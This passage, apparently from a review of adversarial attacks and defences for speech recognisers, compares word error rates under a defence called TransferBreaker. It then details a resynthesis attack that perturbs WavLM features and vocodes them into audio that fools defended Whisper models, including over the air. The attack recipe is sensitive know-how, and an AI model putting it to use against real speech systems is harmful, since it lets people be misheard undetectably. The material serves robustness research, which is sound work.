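| Whisper medium, TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
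| wav2vec 2.0 large, ordinary | 12.2 | 22.6 | 29.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, TransferBreaker | 16.8 | 20.7 | 25.1 |
| MMS, ordinary | 8.9 | 15.6 | 20.1 |
| MMS, TransferBreaker | 10.7 | 14.1 | 17.2 |

TransferBreaker reduced the damage in every case, though it left Whisper with slightly more errors in chatter because its clean WER was higher to begin with. The two CTC models benefited more, perhaps because Whisper already handles chatter well. Part of the benefit may also come from the term that ties the encoder to the public model, which could keep fine-tuning from eroding the public model's existing robustness. Scores for the unmodified public models, or for standard adversarial fine-tuning, would help separate these effects.

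Adversarial training seems to make speech recognisers modestly better in ordinary noise, but usually slightly worse at transcribing clean speech. Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models often did worse than ordinary CLIP on difficult natural images, so the benefit may depend on the kind of data and the training method.

### Attacks that resynthesise the speech

All of these defences assume that the attacker adds a small sound to the waveform. Liao and colleagues removed that limit in June 2026 with their attack that alters speech inside WavLM. If $E(x)$ is WavLM's sequence of features for a recording and $V$ is a vocoder, the network that turns features back into sound, the attacked audio is

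$$x_{\text{adv}} = V\big(E(x)+\delta\big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert \le 0.1\,\lVert E(x)\rVert$$

Over 50 steps, the attack adjusts $\delta$ to raise Whisper small's loss on the correct transcript, with penalties for abrupt changes in the features and excess high-frequency sound. A vocoder doesn't reproduce the original waveform sample by sample, so its output can sound similar to the original even if most of the samples have changed. An SNR limit therefore doesn't describe this kind of change well.

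They then tested the audio on defended versions of Whisper small without adapting it to the defences. The table shows WERs on LibriSpeech. The momentum attack is the most effective of the older methods against these defences.

| Attack | No defence: WER (%) | Adversarial training: WER (%) | Low-pass filter: WER (%) | Generative clean-up: WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
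| PGD | 61.1 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 8.4 |
| PGD with momentum and smoothed gradients | 78.8 | 30.3 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| Resynthesised speech | 75.4 | 71.3 | 68.4 | 70.9 |

Adversarial training almost completely stops the PGD perturbations, but these were generated using the undefended model, and an attacker with the defended model's weights would do better. It gives little protection against the resynthesised speech. Three other forms of adversarial training gave WERs of 67% to 71%. Liao and colleagues found the same pattern in Mandarin. The English audio also raised the WER of an undefended Whisper large to 53.0%.

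Resynthesis alone doesn't cause these errors. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of the objective that targets the recogniser, the WER was only 6.6%. The defended models had trained only against changes to the waveform or features of the original recording, so training on resynthesised speech might still protect them.

Ten volunteers compared clean and attacked clips and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they heard attacked clips alone, they reported no noticeable distortion in 92%. They transcribed the attacked speech with a WER of 5.5%, so the words were still clear to people. The study doesn't report how often volunteers heard a difference between two identical clips, which would have given the 86% a baseline.

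The attack also worked over the air, at least in one indoor setting. Liao and colleagues played 100 utterances from three people through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The WER was 7.5% for the original speech and 78.2% for the attacked speech.
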